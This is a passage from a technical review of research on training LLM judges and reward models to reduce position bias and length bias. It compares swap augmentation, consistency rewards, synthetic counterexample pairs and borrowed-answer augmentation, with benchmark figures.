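The two orderings of a pair are separate training examples, so the loss has no term that compares the judge's verdicts on them. After training, the judge may still change its verdict on many new pairs when the answers are swapped, favouring the first slot on some pairs and the second on others.

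Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for each correct verdict gives a judge no incentive to pick the same answer in both orders when it can't tell which answer is better. If it always picks the first answer, it is right in one of the two orders and gets a total reward of 1. If it guesses which answer is better and picks that answer in both orders, it gets 2 or 0, which also averages 1.

### Swapping compared with more data and harder pairs

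The first test of swap augmentation was for JudgeLM in 2023. JudgeLM scores both answers in a pair, and equal scores count as a tie. Zhu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version on 3,500 pairs and then varied one thing at a time:

| Change to the 7B judge trained on 3,500 pairs | Consistent | Favoured first | Favoured second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 19.8% | 6.7% |
| Swapped copies added | 78.9% | 15.3% | 5.8% |
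| Explanation before the scores | 74.4% | 15.1% | 10.6% |
| 10,000 pairs | 78.3% | 17.3% | 4.5% |
| Reference answer in every prompt | 81.2% | 11.6% | 7.2% |
| 33B model | 85.2% | 9.3% | 5.5% |

Swapping the answer order in training removed about a fifth of the inconsistent verdicts. The judge still favoured the first slot far more often than the second, although its training data favoured neither. Training on 10,000 pairs without swapping raised consistency by almost as much, and a larger model or a reference answer raised it by more. These alternatives all help the judge recognise the better answer without changing the answer order. Some of the gain from swapping may come from the additional training examples.

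When the judge wrote its explanation before the scores, the gap between the two slots shrank from 13.1 to 4.5 points, but its verdicts became only one point more consistent when the answers were swapped. The gap shrank mostly because some inconsistent verdicts that had favored one slot now favored the other. Measuring only the gap would have made the improvement look much larger than it was.

Reference answers helped only when the judge had been trained with them. When Zhu and colleagues gave a reference answer to a judge that had been trained without any, its consistency fell to 67.8%, and it favoured the answer shown first on 29.4% of pairs.

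The judge probably didn't learn its preference for the first slot from its teacher, GPT-4, which favoured the second slot on 8.1% of pairs and the first on 6.1%.

Swapping may also matter less when there is more training data. With 100,000 pairs, the 7B judge was 82.6% consistent without any special techniques. Adding swap augmentation and training both with and without reference answers raised this to 83.6%. For the 33B judge, the same combination raised consistency from 87.9% to 91.4%, compared with 85.8% for GPT-4.

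Park and colleagues ran a similar test a year later with OffsetBias, their set of hard synthetic pairs whose rejected answers are fluent but wrong. They trained Llama 3 8B on ordinary preference data, with and without the hard pairs, and measured how often each judge picked the same answer in both orders. HHH is a set of 221 pairs for testing whether a judge prefers helpful, honest and harmless answers.

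| Training data | LLMBar | HHH | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 87.8% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary pairs, swapped | 82.6% | 83.7% | 78.6% |
| Ordinary and hard pairs, swapped | 91.9% | 90.0% | 88.4% |
| Ordinary and hard pairs, not swapped | 88.5% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| As above but swapped, without the planted-error pairs | 88.1% | 93.7% | 80.7% |
| As above but swapped, without the off-topic pairs | 79.2% | 89.6% | 86.7% |

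Park and colleagues conclude that training on both answer orders, or swap augmentation, doesn't significantly improve agreement between a judge's verdicts in the two orders. Without it, agreement fell by 3.4 points on LLMBar, rose by 3.2 on HHH and barely changed on MT-Bench. The changes on LLMBar and HHH amount to about 14 and 7 pairs, so they could be noise. Swap augmentation did improve accuracy, from 76.4% to 81.4% on LLMBar and from 78.7% to 80.5% on MT-Bench.

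Adding the hard pairs had a much larger effect. Average agreement rose from 79.5% to 89.0%, above GPT-4o's 85.9%. Both versions of the judge had trained on swapped pairs. The hard pairs may have made swapping more effective, since a slot preference causes more errors on pairs that the judge finds difficult. But the judge that trained on hard pairs without swapping was also steadier on all three test sets than the one that trained on swapped ordinary pairs, so the hard pairs must have helped in some other way too.

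The most likely reason is that the judge has become better at distinguishing good answers from bad ones. Order decides only the pairs whose quality gap is smaller than the slot preference. If the gaps follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the slot preference is 0.5, order decides 38% of pairs. Halving the slot preference reduces this to 20%, and so does doubling all the gaps. Training a judge to detect serious errors widens the gaps in its assessments, so order decides fewer pairs even if the slot preference stays the same.

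### Rewarding verdicts that are right in both orders

A developer can also reward consistency directly. Whitehouse and colleagues trained the J1 judge with GRPO on about 22,000 synthetic pairs, generating five judgments for each prompt. They put both orders of a pair in the same training batch so that the reward for one order can depend on the verdict in the other. In the version with a consistency reward, the judge receives a reward of 1 only if it is right in both orders.

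Unlike a reward for each correct verdict, a reward given only when both verdicts are correct favors consistent guesses over position bias. On a pair that the judge can't decide, always picking the first answer is never rewarded, while picking the same answer in both orders is rewarded half the time. If the judgments in the two orders are independent and correct with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the expected reward is $p_1p_2$. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.27, while 0.6 and 0.6 give 0.36, although average accuracy is the same.

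Whitehouse and colleagues compared several judges on PPE Correctness, which has 12,700 pairs with checkable answers. The untrained judge is Llama 3.1 8B, the starting point for the other 8B judges. EvalPlanner was trained on J1's pairs in two rounds of DPO. The last two columns of the table are calculated from each judge's accuracy in the two answer orders.

| Judge | Flips | Right in both orders | Right in one order | Right in neither |
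|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 8B | 44.1% | 30.2% | 48.4% | 21.4% |
| EvalPlanner, 8B | 25.7% | 37.3% | 30.8% | 31.9% |
| J1, 8B, one random order | 36.7% | 38.3% | 39.3% | 22.4% |
| J1, 8B, both orders | 36.8% | 39.1% | 39.4% | 21.5% |
| J1, 8B, consistency reward | 28.7% | 43.9% | 28.8% | 27.3% |
| J1, 70B, both orders | 21.9% | 61.2% | 22.8% | 16.0% |

Training J1 on one random order per pair reduced verdict flips from 44.1% to 36.7%, and adding the second order had no further effect. This is expected, because random ordering already puts the better answer in each slot about equally often, so the judge gains no advantage in training by favouring one slot.

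The consistency reward reduced flips to 28.7%, but average accuracy barely changed, at 58.3% compared with 58.8%. The share of pairs on which the judge was right in only one order fell by 10.6 points, while the share it got right in both orders rose by 4.8 points and the share it got right in neither rose by 5.8.

Training on both orders is not always an improvement if it replaces flipped verdicts with consistent mistakes. A user who runs both orders can detect a flip and treat the pair as a tie or ask a person, but can't tell a consistent mistake from a consistent correct verdict. If the user runs only one order, the judges with and without this training are about equally accurate.

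GRPO may explain why so many flips remain. It compares judgments of the same prompt, and the two orders are different prompts. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first in all five samples of each order, all five earn 1 in one order and 0 in the other. The rewards within each order are identical, so the judge learns nothing from that pair. The same happens with the consistency reward, because all ten judgments earn 0. Neither reward can directly correct a position preference that never varies between samples.

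Without the consistency reward, the 70B judge, which started from a stronger model, flipped on 21.9% of pairs. This also suggests that ability matters, although the rate is still high for a judge trained on both orders.

### Steadier verdicts that are wrong more often

On PPE Correctness, EvalPlanner had the lowest flip rate of the pairwise 8B judges, 25.7%, but its average accuracy was slightly lower than the untrained model's (52.7% compared with 54.4%). The share of pairs that neither flipped nor were right in both orders was 37.0%, up from 25.7% for the untrained model.

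The judge got some of those pairs right in one order. Before training, it was right in exactly one order on 48.4% of pairs, but only 44.1% count as flips. In the rest, it probably gave no readable verdict in the other order. The share of pairs it got right in neither order, which doesn't depend on how these cases are counted, rose from 21.4% to 31.9% after training. EvalPlanner therefore became more consistent largely by giving the same wrong verdict in both orders on more pairs.

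The results on JudgeBench are less favourable to EvalPlanner and more favourable to training on both orders:

| Judge | Flips | Right in both orders | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, swapped order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 8B | 37.4% | 32.3% | 67.4% | 42.3% |
| EvalPlanner, 8B | 30.5% | 30.3% | 38.2% | 62.8% |
| J1, 8B, one random order | 32.9% | 36.6% | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| J1, 8B, both orders | 27.7% | 42.0% | 63.1% | 51.4% |
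| J1, 8B, consistency reward | 26.0% | 45.4% | 52.3% | 64.6% |
| J1, 70B, both orders | 20.6% | 60.0% | 68.9% | 72.6% |

Here the second order did appear to help J1, reducing flips from 32.9% to 27.7%. But the test has only 350 pairs, so the difference is only 18 pairs and could be due to chance. PPE Correctness, where the second order showed no effect, has 36 times as many pairs.

### Did the favoured slot change?

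The untrained judge was 25 points more accurate in the original order, while EvalPlanner was 25 points more accurate in the swapped order. It is tempting to conclude that training moved the judge's preference from the first slot to the second, but this depends on where the correct answers are. If a slot preference is about equally strong on all pairs,

$$\text{acc}_{\text{original}}-\text{acc}_{\text{swapped}}=(2f-1)(A_1-A_2),$$

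where $f$ is the share of pairs whose correct answer comes first in the original order, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the judge's accuracies when the correct answer is in the first and second slot.

If the correct answer comes first in half of the pairs, a judge's accuracy will be the same in both orders, however strongly it prefers one position. PPE Correctness is probably close to this split, because the untrained judge's accuracy was 54.7% in one order and 54.1% in the other, even though it changed its choice on 44.1% of pairs when the answers were swapped. Similar accuracy in both orders is therefore no evidence that a judge ignores position.

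On JudgeBench, the gaps are large, so the correct answers would have to be very unevenly placed. The difference between $A_1$ and $A_2$ can't exceed the share of pairs on which a judge is right in only one order, which is 40.4% for EvalPlanner. Its gap of 24.6 points therefore requires at least 80% of the correct answers to be in the same slot. If both judges saw the pairs in the same original order, $f$ is the same for both, and the opposite signs of their gaps mean that the favoured slot changed. But without knowing $f$, one can't tell which slot either judge favoured.

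In the three 8B versions of J1, too, balanced training seems to have weakened the preference for a position without determining which position the judge prefers. The versions started from the same model and trained on the same pairs, but the answer order that gives better results switches from one version to the next, with gaps of 11 to 12 points between the two orders.

### Later methods that train for consistency

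*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) also adds a consistency reward to GRPO, for both multiple-choice questions and judging. With this training, Qwen3 32B reached 91.6% consistency on MT-Bench, though its performance was already high beforehand. Qwen3 8B reached 60.1% accuracy on JudgeBench. A few measures became slightly worse.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) randomises the order of the answers when its judge, Rubric-ARM, supplies rewards for training another model. It also tested other judges already trained to evaluate answers. Changing the order moved RRM-7B's accuracy by 46.2 points, from 75.8% to about 30%, on the instruction-following part of PPE. It moved the accuracy of two versions of RM-R1-7B by 9.9 and 11.9 points on InfoBench, another instruction-following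 test. Training a model as a judge therefore doesn't guarantee a small position bias. Rubric-ARM's accuracy was stable across orders, which is evidence that it doesn't favour either position much on these tests, but not that its individual verdicts rarely change with the order.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) takes preference pairs, adds features that tend to mislead judges, and checks that the better answer is still better. The judge first learns to imitate GPT-4o's written reasoning on 100 examples for each type of bias, then trains with GRPO on the altered pairs. The reward depends on finding the better answer despite the added feature, so the judge is trained to tell better answers from worse ones and to resist bias at the same time.

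Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, combined three training stages. They started from 100,000 JudgeLM records and sampled about 7,900 of them, removing invalid comparisons and raising the share of hard cases from 6.1% to 16.8%. The first slot won 47.1% of the sampled comparisons and the second won 48.9%, so the labels gave little reason to prefer either slot. The finished dataset, FairJudge-16K, contains examples for all three stages:

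- In supervised fine-tuning, the judge learns to apply a written set of criteria, explain its reasoning and give a verdict.
- In DPO, it learns to prefer one judgment of a pair over another. The inputs vary in answer order, length and formatting while their meaning stays the same.
- In GRPO, it receives rewards intended to make its pointwise scores agree with its pairwise verdicts.

The DPO stage is meant to reduce position and length bias, but its design is not entirely clear. In the main description, the rejected judgments show a systematic bias. In the technical appendix, the chosen judgment comes from a stronger teacher and the rejected one from the current judge or a weaker one. A judge could learn many things from the appendix's pairs besides ignoring order and length, and it could also pick up any bias in the teacher.

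The GRPO "consistency reward" trains the pairwise and pointwise modes to match the same reference scores. A pairwise verdict gets full reward if it matches the reference scores, and a pointwise score gets less reward the further it is from the reference. The formula never compares verdicts on the two orders of a pair, so the reward is also less specific than its name suggests.

FairJudge's 8B version agreed with human labels on 76.8% of PandaLM's test pairs, compared with 69.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it started from. Without the DPO stage, it agreed on 75.7%. Agreement between pointwise and pairwise verdicts rose from 60.6% to 65.5% on a benchmark built with the same method as the training data. *FairJudge* claims in its abstract to reduce "selected non-semantic biases", but it reports neither a flip rate nor a separate measure of length bias. The higher agreement is evidence of a better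 judge overall, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from reducing position or length bias.

### Scoring each answer separately

Pointwise training avoids answer order. Whitehouse and colleagues split each synthetic pair into two prompts, one for each answer, and the judge scored each answer from 0 to 10, with up to one decimal place. The judge earned a reward of 1 if it scored the chosen answer higher. The training data needed no scores from people or a teacher model.

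A pointwise judge can produce ties instead of flips. The untrained 8B model gave both answers the same score on 25.1% of the pairs in PPE Correctness, and training reduced this to 9.4%. The chosen answer scored higher on 53.8% of pairs, while the pairwise judge with the consistency reward was right in both orders on 43.9%.

This comparison makes pointwise judging look more accurate than it is. If a coin toss decides the ties, the pointwise judge is right on 58.5% of pairs, almost the same as the pairwise judge's 58.3% in a single order. The advantage of pointwise judging is that it leaves fewer pairs undecided. Scoring two answers takes two judgments, as does comparing them in both orders. The pointwise judge then has a verdict on 91% of pairs and is right on 59% of those, while the pairwise judge gives the same verdict in both orders on 71% of pairs and is right on 62% of those.

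The 70B pointwise judge tied more often than the 8B version, on 13.7% of pairs compared with 9.4% in PPE Correctness, and on 16.6% compared with 8.0% in JudgeBench. On pairs labelled by human preference, the 70B pointwise judge was only 50.6% accurate with one score per answer, while the pairwise judge reached 66.3%. Averaging 32 scores per answer raised the pointwise judge's accuracy to 65.1%, since averages rarely tie, but this takes 32 times as many judgments.

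Pointwise judges can still be sensitive to the order of other things in the prompt. Many choose a score from a rubric, which lists what an answer must do to earn each score. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) treated this as a multiple-choice question and tested whether judges favour particular positions in the list. They used ten orderings of a five-point rubric, with each score appearing in each position twice. A judge that ignored the order would pick each position 20% of the time.

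On SummEval, the set of rated summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the score listed last 31.4% of the time and the one listed first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first, picking it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. When a judge scored several criteria at once, moving a criterion to a different place in the list changed its average score by up to 0.80 points on the five-point scale. These results may not apply to J1, because Xu and colleagues tested general models rather than judges trained to score answers, and J1's pointwise prompt has no list of described scores.

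This bias can distort comparisons by pulling scores toward a particular value. Unlike a preference for answer A or B, it doesn't automatically favor one answer, because every answer is scored with the same fixed rubric. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each question, once with a fixed rubric order and once with scores averaged over the ten orderings. The top answer differed on 15% to 41% of questions, depending on the judge and the dataset. Position bias probably explains only part of this, since GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no position preference but still changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of questions. Averaging can also separate answers that would otherwise tie for first, because it produces finer scores than a single whole number.

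## Can synthetic pairs reduce a judge's preference for length, and when do they increase it?

Synthetic pairs can weaken a preference for length, but the evidence is better for reward models than for judges that write out a verdict. In the most direct test, Park and colleagues trained the same judge with and without their OffsetBias pairs and compared the results on EvalBiasBench, a set of 80 cases that they selected, edited or wrote to cover six kinds of bias. In the 17 cases that test length, the wrong answer is longer. Each judge saw every case in both orders, so it made 34 judgments on length.

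Llama 3 8B got 8 of the 34 right (23.5%) before any training as a judge. After training on ordinary preference data it got 26 right (76.5%), and with the synthetic pairs added it got 29 right (85.3%). Most of the improvement therefore came with the ordinary data. The synthetic pairs added three correct judgments, which could easily be due to chance.

The synthetic pairs helped much more with some other biases. In one group of cases, the user asks for something like a summary but forgets to include the text, and the wrong answer makes up the missing content. Training on ordinary data lowered the judge's score on these cases from 16 of 26 to 9, and adding the synthetic pairs raised it to 24. Neither answer was more than twice as long as the other, so length is unlikely to explain the change.

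Training on ordinary data greatly improved the judge's score on the length cases, even though longer answers often win in such data. The judge probably learned to recognise more errors, and this outweighed its preference for length. Suppose that the preference multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 1.5, and that the errors the judge detects favour the shorter answer 5 to 1. The judge then picks the shorter answer with a probability of 5/6.5, or 77%. Removing the preference would raise this to 83%. If the judge instead detected more errors, so that they favoured the shorter answer 7.5 to 1, the probability would also rise to 83%, with the preference unchanged. A higher score on the length cases therefore doesn't show that the preference has changed.

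Park and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of their synthetic pairs. Training on faulty answers may have made the judge more sensitive to errors, or training against GPT-4's style may have made the judge less likely to favor that style. They also found that the judge trained without these pairs still had some preference for length. On LLMBar, it became less accurate when the wrong answer was more than twice as long as the right one. Repeating this measurement on the judge trained with the pairs would show whether they removed this preference.

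The result for a reward model is stronger. Its accuracy on the length cases rose from 41.2% to 82.4%, or from 7 of the 17 pairs to 14. Order makes no difference here because a reward model scores each answer separately. If the two models were equally accurate, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

However, some of the gain could come from blending models rather than from the synthetic pairs. The researchers trained a second model on the OffsetBias pairs and 71,500 pairs from the first model's training data, then blended the weights of the two models. Testing whether the blending helped would require another blend made without the OffsetBias pairs. The blended model also got worse at cases where the wrong answer repeats familiar knowledge, with 7 of 12 correct, down from 11.

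### Do pairs that favour one strong writer make the preference worse?

Several older open judges do much worse on the length cases than a coin toss, which would get half of them right:

| Model | Type | Correct on the length cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General | 91.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | General | 61.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | General | 35.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | General | 20.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | General | 0.0% |
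| Prometheus 2 7B | Trained judge | 17.6% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | Trained judge | 14.7% |
| Auto-J 13B | Trained judge | 11.8% |
| PandaLM | Trained judge | 0.0% |

In one of these cases, the user asks for a quick adventure story that includes the words "sailors" and "boat". The short story contains both words and the long one contains neither. Auto-J chose the long story, and its explanation listed effective use of the given words as a strength.

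Park and colleagues attribute the bias to training data in which GPT-4 wrote most of the chosen answers, which tended to be longer than the rejected ones. But the scores don't show that the training pairs caused the bias, because the judges differ in their starting models, training data and prompts. Llama 2 70B scored zero without any training as a judge, so a judge built on a model of that generation may have had the bias before that training.

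The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is between Prometheus 2 8x7B and Mixtral 8x7B, the model it was trained from. Prometheus 2 was right 5 times out of 34 and Mixtral 12 times, so training may have strengthened the preference for length. However, the difference is only seven judgments, and the prompts were different. Training Llama 3 8B on preference data weakened its preference for length.

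It is also unclear whether such judges inherit the preference from the model that labelled their data. GPT-4 supplied Auto-J's training judgments, and GPT-4o, a later model from the same developer, got 31 of the 34 length cases right. A student model could do worse than its teacher because it detects fewer errors and has little besides length to judge by.

Testing whether the link between length and label causes the preference for length requires changing that link while leaving the rest of the data alone. Singhal and colleagues came close to this by removing pairs from three datasets, and the preference disappeared on forum answers, though their reward models output only a score. For a judge, a developer could train one model on each of three versions of a dataset, with the longer answer chosen in 30%, 50% and 70% of pairs, and then test all three models on the same padded answers.

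Even a small imbalance can have a large effect on verdicts. If a judge learns to assign a probability of 0.6 to the longer of two otherwise equal answers, but always outputs the more probable letter, it picks the longer one every time.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly models rely on length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness by editing answers to add these features. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having the feature and being preferred was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people. The models tested preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs. The four reward models had been trained on the Skywork collection, which includes OffsetBias, so adding counterexamples to a large dataset doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore length.

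A preference that looks stronger than the one in the training data is not necessarily a mistake. In a sample of the Skywork data, an answer with list formatting beat one without it 65.5% of the time, while the reward models chose the edited version with a list in 89.5% of pairs. But people preferred lists about as strongly as the models did on the same edited pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people may notice a feature more when little else differs between the answers.

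### Balancing which answer is longer

An obvious way to counter a judge's preference for length is to select training pairs so that the longer answer is the preferred one half the time. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* for RISE-Judge, a 32-billion-parameter judge built on Qwen2.5. They took labelled pairs from mathematics and general preference datasets and had GPT-4o judge each pair in both orders. If GPT-4o was right both times, they used its written judgments for supervised fine-tuning. They used the other pairs for DPO, to train the judge to prefer its own correct judgments to its incorrect ones.

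The researchers also balanced the sources of the mathematics solutions. They took some directly from the MATH dataset and assembled others from separately labelled steps. A correct solution was equally likely to come from either source, so the judge couldn't use the source to guess which solutions were correct.

RISE-Judge scored 92.7% on RewardBench, compared with 87.0% for Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, the general chat version of the same model. This shows that a judge trained on balanced pairs can be very accurate. But Yu and colleagues did not train a version on unbalanced pairs or measure length bias, so we cannot tell how much the balancing contributed. FairJudge, which varies length in its DPO stage, has the same limitation.

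A dataset can also be balanced overall but imbalanced within subsets. Suppose half of the pairs have a large difference in length, and the longer answer is chosen in 80% of them. In the other half the difference is small, and the longer answer is chosen in 20%. The longer answer is chosen in 50% of all pairs, but a judge can still learn to pick it whenever the difference is large. Singhal and colleagues avoided this problem by balancing the pairs separately for each size of difference.

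Splitting the data into two training stages can create a similar problem. If GPT-4o favours longer answers, it will fail more often on pairs where the correct answer is short, and the pairs it fails on go to the DPO stage. Even if the dataset was balanced before the split, the longer answer would then be correct more often in the fine-tuning data, and the shorter answer more often in the DPO data. The developer therefore has to check the length balance within each stage.

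Balancing has a drawback when longer answers really do tend to be better. Singhal and colleagues' reward models all became less accurate after balancing. Some of that loss is desirable, since the original models got part of their accuracy from favoring longer answers. The rest may come from having fewer pairs to learn from.

### Lengthening the rejected answer

A developer can add new pairs in which the longer answer loses, rather than remove existing pairs. OffsetBias does this with fluent answers that contain a serious error. Bharadwaj and colleagues edit existing answers, which gives the developer more control over what changes.

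The first step was to design a test that separates length from other features. For 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a language model rewrote an answer to make it more verbose, then rewrote the verbose version to make it short again. The test compares only the two rewrites, so any quirks from rewriting should appear in both, leaving length as the main difference.

The method doesn't isolate length completely. In the paper's example, the short answer gives three benefits of exercise: a healthier heart, stronger muscles and less stress. The longer version adds that the exercise should be aerobic and last at least 30 minutes a day, and that it lowers the stress hormone cortisol. A reader might reasonably prefer the longer version, so the researchers collected three human judgments for each pair and compared the models' preferences with the majority judgment.

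For training, they looked for Skywork pairs in which neither answer showed the feature. GPT-4o then rewrote the rejected answer to add it, and the chosen answer was left unchanged. The rejected answer in each new pair is therefore longer, but it was already the worse answer before the rewrite. Because the pairs differ in quality as well as length, a reward model could get them right by continuing to use the original difference in quality. If the rewrite adds useful information, as in the exercise example, the label may even become wrong.

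The researchers added ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena and continued training the reward models on the combined data. They measured skew, which is how often a model prefers the edited version, and miscalibration, which is how often its choice differs from the human majority. The training reduced the skew towards longer answers, but miscalibration on length fell by only 3.4 percentage points, compared with 17.1 for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness.

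The two measures can differ because a model can choose the longer answer as often as people do, but in different pairs. If people and the model each prefer the longer answer in 50 of 100 pairs, but their choices are unrelated, they will disagree on about 50 pairs. Training on pairs in which the longer answer always loses can lower the model's overall preference for length, but it gives the model few examples of when extra length is useful. This may be less of a problem for vagueness, because a vague answer is rarely the better one.

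Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), which differed from people most on length and vagueness. Only the reward models were trained on the synthetic pairs, so it is unknown whether the same pairs would correct a judge that writes explanations.

### Answers borrowed from other prompts

A third approach needs no new text. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma 2 9B to read a prompt and two answers and output A or B. They call it a reward model, but it works like an LLM judge that gives no explanation. The chosen answer was the longer one in about 60% of the 700,000 preference pairs in the training data.

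For each prompt, the researchers took the two original answers and the four answers to two other randomly chosen prompts. Each original answer counts as better than each borrowed one, because the borrowed ones respond to different prompts, and this gives eight new pairs. Any two borrowed answers count as a tie, because neither is relevant, and this gives six more.

The eight new pairs with a winner remove the link between length and label almost automatically. The winners include both chosen and rejected answers from the original data, and so do the losers, in the same proportions. On average, the longer answer therefore wins half of these pairs. Combined with the original pair, in which the longer answer wins 60% of the time, the overall share is

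$$\frac{0.6 + 8 \times 0.5}{9} = 51\%.$$

The ties counter a preference for length more directly. When both answers are irrelevant, the correct output is a probability of 0.5 for each, so training penalises a model that favours the longer one.

Most of the new pairs are easy, so Liu and colleagues ran the original model on a random half of them and kept those on which its probability was off by at least 0.2. In the final dataset of 2.4 million examples, the chosen answers were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones. The filter could explain this, because a model that favours length will make more mistakes when the irrelevant answer is long, and the filter keeps those pairs.

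To test each reward model's effect, they used it to label answers by another copy of Gemma 2 9B, trained that copy on the labels with DPO, and tested the trained copy on AlpacaEval. They also tested ODIN, an earlier method that changes the training objective instead of the pairs. ODIN gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality, and trains the quality output to be independent of length.

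| Reward model used for labelling | Average answer, characters | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 2,416 | 41.1% | 33.5% |
| With borrowed answers | 1,723 | 43.3% | 52.5% |
| With borrowed answers, no ties | 1,722 | 43.2% | 51.7% |
| ODIN | 1,559 | 37.1% | 48.3% |

The borrowed answers made the trained model's output 29% shorter without lowering its raw win rate. The ties made almost no difference. ODIN produced the shortest answers but had the lowest raw win rate. This could mean that ODIN removed useful content or that the AlpacaEval judge still preferred longer answers.

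In a simpler test, Gemma wrote 64 answers to each prompt and the reward model picked the best one. The average length of the chosen answer fell from 2,992 characters with the original reward model to 1,770 with the retrained one, while the raw win rate rose from 57.6% to 63.0%. This result is clearer because Gemma was not trained further, so the difference reflects the preferences of the two reward models. It doesn't show whether the retrained model is neutral about length, which would require comparing the length of its choices with the average length of all the candidates.

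In theory, a model could learn from this data and still prefer longer answers. It could pick the relevant answer when only one is relevant, call a tie when neither is, and pick the longer answer when both are. The original pairs are the only ones with two relevant answers, and the longer answer still wins 60% of them. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that training on the augmented data removes the effect of length, but it assumes that the effect doesn't depend on whether the answers are relevant. The shorter answers in their experiments suggest that the model did not learn this rule, or at least not fully.

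Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, improving by 14 points on difficult chat but falling by 4 points on reasoning. The researchers suggest that features such as length matter less in mathematics and coding. The new pairs also train the model to check relevance, which helps little when two solutions address the same problem and one contains a mistake. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found borrowed answers effective, and Singhal and colleagues had similar success with a related method.

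### When the correction goes too far

Park and colleagues warn that their pairs could introduce a bias toward shorter answers. The length cases in EvalBiasBench cannot reveal this bias because the wrong answer is always the longer one, so a judge that always picked the shorter answer would get a perfect score.

Over-correction shows up only when a test also includes pairs in which the longer answer is better. Soumik uses padded and truncated answers for this purpose and sets out what different kinds of judges should do with them. The same reasoning gives a prediction for an over-corrected judge:

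| Judge | Original against padded copy | Complete answer against truncated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers length | Picks the padded copy | Picks the complete answer |
| Responds to quality | Picks the original or calls a tie | Picks the complete answer |
| Over-corrected | Picks the original | Picks the truncated copy |
| Responds to neither | Splits evenly | Splits evenly |

Soumik's truncated copies are missing about 60% of the text, so a judge would prefer them only if it had a strong bias against length. A test that cut only one necessary sentence could detect a milder bias, because the loss in quality would be smaller.

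*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) describes a test for judges of answers about images that also covers both directions. Some pairs set a long correct chain of reasoning against a short incorrect one, and others do the reverse. A further group sets a bare correct answer against a long incorrect explanation. Because the short answer is always correct in that group, including it in an overall score would favour a judge over-corrected towards brevity. Reporting accuracy separately for long and short correct answers avoids this problem. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* measures length bias by subtracting the accuracy for short correct answers from the accuracy for long ones, so a negative value suggests a preference for brevity.

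By this measure, the four newer reward models in the mathematics test from *One Bias After Another* score between −7.5 and −25 points. The researchers interpret these scores as over-correction, because the models' training was supposed to remove length bias.

This is the clearest measured case, but its cause is uncertain because the experiment compared finished models instead of training the same model with and without a correction for length. The newer models may have learned from mathematics data in which long solutions were more often wrong. Their preference for brevity would then be another shortcut learned from the training data, which could arise without any correction for length.

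The same four models tended to give longer answers higher scores on RewardBench 2, a newer set of test questions. The rank correlation between an answer's length and its score ranged from 0.27 to 0.47. This doesn't prove a preference for length, because the longer answers may be better. But a model can look over-corrected on arithmetic and still tend to give long answers higher scores on other material, so a developer who measured only one of the two could easily correct in the wrong direction.

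Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models before and after training and found over-correction, though for features other than length. Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before training, the models had preferred lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often. The new pairs still marked responses with these features as the worse ones, which pushed the models further from human choices. Training on such pairs lowers a preference whether or not it was already too strong, so a developer should measure the bias before making the pairs.

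Changing the training objective carries the same risk. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a penalty of adjustable strength that discourages a reward model from relying on length. The researchers had the model rank 50 sampled answers to each prompt. The stronger the penalty, the higher the model ranked short answers. They describe this as a reduction in length bias, but the ranking alone doesn't show at which strength the model becomes neutral and at which it starts to favor short answers.

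A neutral judge may not be one whose scores have zero correlation with length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often prefer thorough explanations, which tend to be longer, and that some users ask for long answers. The human comparisons by Hu and colleagues support this. A reward model whose scores had no correlation with length would undervalue detail on questions that call for it. A better target is a model that gives no credit for padding but still rewards useful detail, which a single correlation can't measure.

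All of these measurements of over-correction come from reward models. The evidence for the OffsetBias judge is only indirect. Its agreement with human votes on MT-Bench rose from 73.7% to 77.9% when synthetic pairs were added to its training data. A judge that rejected long answers regardless of quality would probably have agreed with humans less often, so severe over-correction is unlikely, but this test could miss a mild bias against length. The training data contained about eight ordinary pairs for each synthetic one, and a larger share of synthetic pairs could have a different effect.

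## Do the effects of training last on new models, new questions and repeated self-training?

Much, but not all, of the accuracy that a judge gains from training carries over to newer models' answers and unfamiliar questions. It is less clear whether reductions in position or length bias last, because the main experiments measured only accuracy. The clearest failures come from models that train repeatedly on their own verdicts. In one experiment, the model's answers more than doubled in length over two rounds. In another, the model increasingly preferred the answer shown first, even though it made every comparison in both orders.

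### Why a correction can wear off

Position bias can get worse even if the judge doesn't change, because order matters most when answers are close in quality. If the quality gaps are normally distributed and order determines the verdict for 38% of pairs, that share will rise to 68% when newer models write answers half as far apart in quality.

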